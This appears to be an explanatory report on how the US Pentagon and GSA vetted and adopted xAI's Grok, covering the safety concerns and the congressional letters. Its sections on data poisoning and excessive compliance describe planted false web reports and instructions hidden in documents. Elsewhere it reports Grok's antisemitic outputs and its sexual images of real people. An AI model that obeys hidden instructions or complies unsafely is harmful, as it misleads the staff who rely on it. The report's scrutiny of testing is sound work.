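When defense officials first agreed to use Grok in February, they considered it less advanced and less reliable than Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. They thought OpenAI's and Google's models were on a par with Claude. Officials told Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult. Any new model would have posed some of this difficulty, because Claude was already built into military systems through Palantir.

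By June, Stanley was praising Grok for features "found in no other frontier AI model". Other leading models can also do the tasks he listed, such as planning and writing reports, so it is unclear which features he meant. Grok may have improved between February and June, and xAI may have adapted it well to military software. But neither the February judgment nor Stanley's came with published test results, and a model can be useful in Maven without being as good as the one it replaced.

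### Warren's request for the contracts

On 6 July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight May agreements. She wanted to know how xAI's February terms differed from them, whether OpenAI's published language still applied, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. She also asked whether the Pentagon planned to change Directive 3000.09, how it checks AI-generated targeting information, and what tests it uses to compare models from different suppliers. Another question concerned "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", which the word "intentional" leaves uncovered in OpenAI's contract.

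Warren complained that the Pentagon had ignored earlier requests from Congress and had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She gave Hegseth until 20 July to answer, in unclassified form where possible.

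## How Grok was vetted and who objected

In March, Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had tested and evaluated Grok at all. Neither the Pentagon nor xAI appears to have published any results. Most of what is known about the government's reviews comes from one Wall Street Journal report of 27 February 2026, which relies largely on unnamed sources. It appeared on the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, so some of those sources may have hoped to influence that dispute. Other reporting supports parts of the account, but much of the later coverage only repeats it.

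### Reviews under the Biden administration

The CDAO declined to use Grok during the Biden administration, according to the Journal's sources. Its staff found it hard to trace the data xAI had used to train the model. They also thought that Grok had weak safeguards and did not follow federal standards for responsible AI, and that xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). The office lacked the evidence it needed to trust the model, though none of these complaints involved a task that Grok had failed. xAI could have supplied some of that evidence later.

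In November 2024 the NSA conducted a classified review of several language models. People familiar with it told the Journal that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not, and that this discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using it. The problems are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they lay in the model or in the way xAI handled data.

Both agencies made their judgments while Biden was in office, so they were looking at models older than Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The NSA tests models before they join GenAI.mil, so it has probably examined Grok again since then, but it has not published any findings.

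### xAI's late addition to the contracts

By July 2025 the CDAO, which had earlier declined Grok, had awarded its maker, xAI, a contract. NBC News reported that month that xAI was a last-minute addition to a programme begun under the Biden administration. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead at the CDAO, told NBC that there had been no talks with X or xAI by the time he left in March 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*. A former contracting official said the award "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. NBC cited a single "former defense employee" in its headline, so this official may be Parham.

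Parham's account is stronger evidence than the Journal's anonymous claims because he put his name to it, and it fits with the CDAO's earlier refusal. But he left four months before the award and could not have seen what happened in between. Grok 3 had come out shortly before he left, which may have given officials a good reason to reconsider. Starting late left them less time for vetting, but it does not prove that they skipped it.

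### The GSA's tests

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, has been more open about its methods. In August 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described them in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. His team planned to run each model without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), then with an ordinary one, then with a "negative" one. Comparing the results helps separate faults in the model from faults in its instructions.

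That month the GSA also opened USAi, a site where federal employees can try different models, but Grok was not among them. According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, a planned deal to offer Grok to agencies had reportedly collapsed after the chatbot posted antisemitic messages in July. The GSA replied that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". Particle News' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of a WIRED report, describes an internal email telling GSA staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the government's purchasing list.

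The GSA made a deal in September to offer Grok 4 to agencies for 42 cents. An official told FedScoop that the safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias, tried to reproduce the July messages and looked for their cause (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, 2025). The agency's data office then approved Grok 4 for use within the safety team's guidelines. This is the best public evidence that a government agency tested and approved a newer Grok, though the official gave no scores.

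Testing continued after Grok was approved for sale. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* reported after the deal that the GSA was keeping Grok off USAi while it ran internal safety tests. By February, according to the Journal, a GSA team had reported to senior officials that Grok's failures went beyond rare cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to do what users asked when it ran without added safeguards. The concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the GSA, according to Wilkins's summary of the Journal's story in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*. Officials had staff add xAI's logo to USAi, but Grok itself was still missing.

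Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency evaluates models rigorously. He said it had "followed established procedures" with Grok and was determined "to keep it on schedule", which presumably refers to the purchasing list. He may well be right about the procedures, but his reply does not address the later report's finding. That report described how Grok behaved without safeguards, while the September approval came with guidelines, so both findings can be true.

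Musk has said something similar about the public chatbot, calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts", according to Tech Policy Press. His remark and Fast Company's reporting make the GSA's finding the best supported of the Journal's claims about Grok's safety.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI team

A team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command. In them, the team questioned whether the model met government standards and ethics. Johnson left in mid-February 2026, partly because he felt that safety and governance had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. When the paper contacted him, he pointed to a LinkedIn post in which he praised his team and said it had been "continually faced with impossible situations".

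The post, as quoted, does not mention Grok, and Johnson has apparently not said publicly that the model was a reason he left. His departure is better evidence of a dispute over the Pentagon's priorities than of a fault in Grok. The memos would be more useful, but they have not been published.

Parnell, the Pentagon spokesman, responded to the Journal by calling xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies". In the statement the paper printed, he did not address the memos. Musk and xAI did not respond.

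Later reporting also raised doubts about Grok's quality. In May, Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) quoted a Pentagon source who said many staff preferred competitors' tools. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers used Claude and Gemini partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". Another source said xAI had lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok did not meet its requirements.

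Reuters also counted more than 400 AI uses with a named supplier in civilian agencies' 2025 records. Only three involved Grok or xAI, while 234 involved OpenAI's technology. The OpenAI figure includes Microsoft Copilot, so it partly reflects software agencies already had. These findings show that Grok was unpopular, but they don't measure its safety. xAI did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

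### Data poisoning and excessive compliance

People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that recent tests showed it was more susceptible to data poisoning than other models. The Journal did not identify the testers, the version of Grok or the size of the difference. No independent report appears to confirm the claim.

An attacker poisons a model by planting false or slanted material in its training data or in the sources it searches. For example, a hostile intelligence service might fill the web with false reports that a port has closed. A logistics officer who asks a model with web search for the best route may then get a needless detour, worded as confidently as a correct answer. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with because the damage is in the model itself and may show up only when a user asks about a particular subject.

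Grok may be more exposed than its rivals because xAI trained it partly on posts from X, where Musk had asked users to contribute "politically incorrect" facts, as MeriTalk reported. Anyone can post on X, including foreign governments. If staff have the live feed from X that the Pentagon promised in December 2025, it would give an attacker another way to reach the model.

An overly compliant model causes trouble even without an attacker. If an analyst suspects that a ship is carrying missile parts and asks for evidence, the model could build a persuasive case out of ambiguous shipping records. An enemy could also hide instructions in a document, and the model might follow them when someone asks it for a summary.

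House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to President Trump in October about a dangerous chatbot error. US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The Democrats did not name the chatbot, so the incident is not evidence against Grok in particular, but it does show that a chatbot's error can influence military operations before anyone checks it.

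The military wants some compliance, because a model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to war planners. Hegseth has said he will not employ one that gets in the way. But following a commander's lawful instructions is different from complying with anyone who words a request cleverly.

US officials judged Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, the Journal reported. Grok's willingness to go along with requests may even explain this finding, the main one in its favour, because a more cautious model might refuse to play an opponent who lies, threatens and escalates. The finding also comes from unnamed sources, but Stanley's sworn declaration gives it some support. According to Fields, he listed "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning" among Grok's functions.

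### The case for using Grok

Supporters can point out that the GSA tested and approved Grok 4, whereas the NSA's warning concerned an older model. They can also cite Stanley's testimony that Grok was already doing useful military work. When the GSA announced its deal, Gruenbaum argued that wide access to advanced models is "essential to building the efficient, accountable government that taxpayers deserve" (GSA, 2025). xAI also committed engineers to help agencies use Grok.

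Hegseth also argues for faster vetting. In his January speech, he said barriers in test and evaluation were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point, since a slow review also does harm if it keeps a good tool from people who need it.

There is also a security argument for offering Grok on GenAI.mil. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reported a June 2026 warning from the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency that staff using unauthorised "shadow AI" tools could leak data. Staff who prefer Grok are much safer using it on GenAI.mil than pasting work documents into the public chatbot.

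These are good arguments for letting staff use Grok for office work. They are weaker arguments for using it in targeting, where the Pentagon would need to know how often Grok is wrong and whether an enemy could manipulate it.

### What IL5 accreditation leaves open

Pentagon officials have answered questions about the use of these models by citing their security level. When ChatGPT Mil and Grok launched in August, NOTUS asked whether staff could use ChatGPT Mil for targeting, intelligence analysis or decisions about using force. An official replied that the tools on GenAI.mil were certified for CUI at IL5 and did not address those uses.

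IL5 accreditation addresses the concern that outsiders could read what staff type into Grok, but it does not show that Grok's answers are correct. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) noted that the Pentagon still needs rules for choosing between models and reviewing what they produce.

If a supply officer asked Grok how many days of fuel a unit had left, an IL5 service would encrypt the question, keep it apart from other customers' data and let only screened staff run the servers. These protections would not stop Grok from misreading the fuel table and giving the officer the wrong number. They also would not undo any poisoning that happened while xAI was training the model.

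Checking for such faults takes different tests. Evaluators would give Grok military tasks with known answers, slip false documents into its sources, ask leading questions and compare its results with those of other models. The Pentagon may have done all of this, but the public cannot see the government versions of these models or the results of any tests on them, a complaint made in a Lawfare essay. Officials have good reason to keep specific weaknesses secret, since an enemy could exploit them, but that reason does not apply to basic facts such as whether an evaluation took place.

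### Controversies over the public chatbot

Public objections to Grok have mostly concerned its behaviour on X. On 8 July 2025, six days before the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". An instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims had apparently been added to its system prompt, and xAI later removed it. The company apologised and blamed a code update. The day after the contract announcement, a senator called the award "dangerous" in a speech recorded in the Congressional Record as *Department of Defense and Grok AI* (2025).

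The episode has some bearing on Grok for Government, which can have different instructions, filters and features but may share the public model's training. A well-trained model should not start praising Hitler because of an instruction not to shy away from claims, which suggests that the version of that time had a deeper weakness that a different system prompt might not fix. At least one agency, the GSA, took this possibility seriously and tried to reproduce the problem before it approved Grok 4.

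In January 2026, days before Hegseth announced Grok for GenAI.mil, users were generating sexualised images of real people with Grok without those people's consent. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation, according to the Associated Press. Researchers estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users, and Musk said he was committed to preventing child exploitation. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reported that French authorities searched X's offices in Paris in February.

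This scandal is much less relevant to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon did not list image generation among Grok's features there, and misuse by anonymous users on X is a different problem from misuse by staff who log in with an identity card. The scandal is still a reason to doubt xAI's judgment about when a product is ready for release, which matters to a customer that has to rely on the company's own testing.

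Hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations also turned up in Google's search results in August 2025. This problem almost entirely concerns the public version of Grok, because a closed government system has no pages for a search engine to find.

### Public Citizen's letters

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has organised three letters asking the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to keep Grok out of the federal government. The first, in late summer 2025, asked OMB to suspend and withdraw Grok. Public Citizen (2025) repeated the request on 29 October, after the GSA had gone ahead with its deal. More than 30 organisations signed the third letter, in February 2026.

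The group argues that Grok breaks the administration's own rules, because Trump had ordered agencies to buy models that are truthful and free of ideological bias. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed in Senate testimony that Grok's antisemitic responses were "the type of behavior" the order was meant to prevent, according to Tech Policy Press. A legal essay in Notice & Comment argued that the government is obliged to suspend Grok until it completes a full safety review.

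OMB does not appear to have replied publicly. Kratsios's answer is an awkward admission, but he was talking about the public chatbot, and most of the group's evidence is also about that version. Public Citizen's demand for independent testing is harder to dismiss because it applies to any version of Grok. In Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, spokesman J.B. Branch said that favouritism towards Musk "cannot substitute for independent testing, enforceable safeguards, and real accountability".

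### Warren's letters

Several senators wrote to Hegseth about Grok. In a letter of 9 February 2026, a group of them cited its record of Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Warren has been the most persistent. Her September 2025 letter focused on how xAI had won its contract. She asked whether officials had discussed it with Musk while he was working for the government, whether his cost-cutting team, DOGE, had reviewed it, what work it covered and how the Pentagon planned to use Grok. She also asked who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”*, 2025).

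She was partly concerned that Musk's companies might benefit from government data he had seen at DOGE. She had no direct evidence that he influenced the award, and her questions were a reasonable way to find out. She gave the Pentagon until 24 September to answer.

Six months later, after xAI's agreement on classified networks, Warren (2026) turned to safety. She asked Hegseth for the agreement and his department's communications with Musk and xAI. She also asked what would stop Grok from leaking secrets and protect it from data poisoning, and whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA, the GSA and Johnson's team had raised. If Hegseth planned to put Grok into critical operational systems, she asked how he would keep it from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. Finally, she asked whether the Pentagon had conducted test and evaluation, "as is typical in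 all other DoD acquisition contexts", and what the tests involved.

Warren relied heavily on the Journal's report, so her letter does not independently confirm it. But her questions about safeguards and testing concern the version of Grok that the military uses, so they would be worth answering even if the Journal's sources were wrong.

Her deadline was 30 March. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered either letter publicly, but Stanley's declaration in June showed that Grok was already part of a targeting programme.
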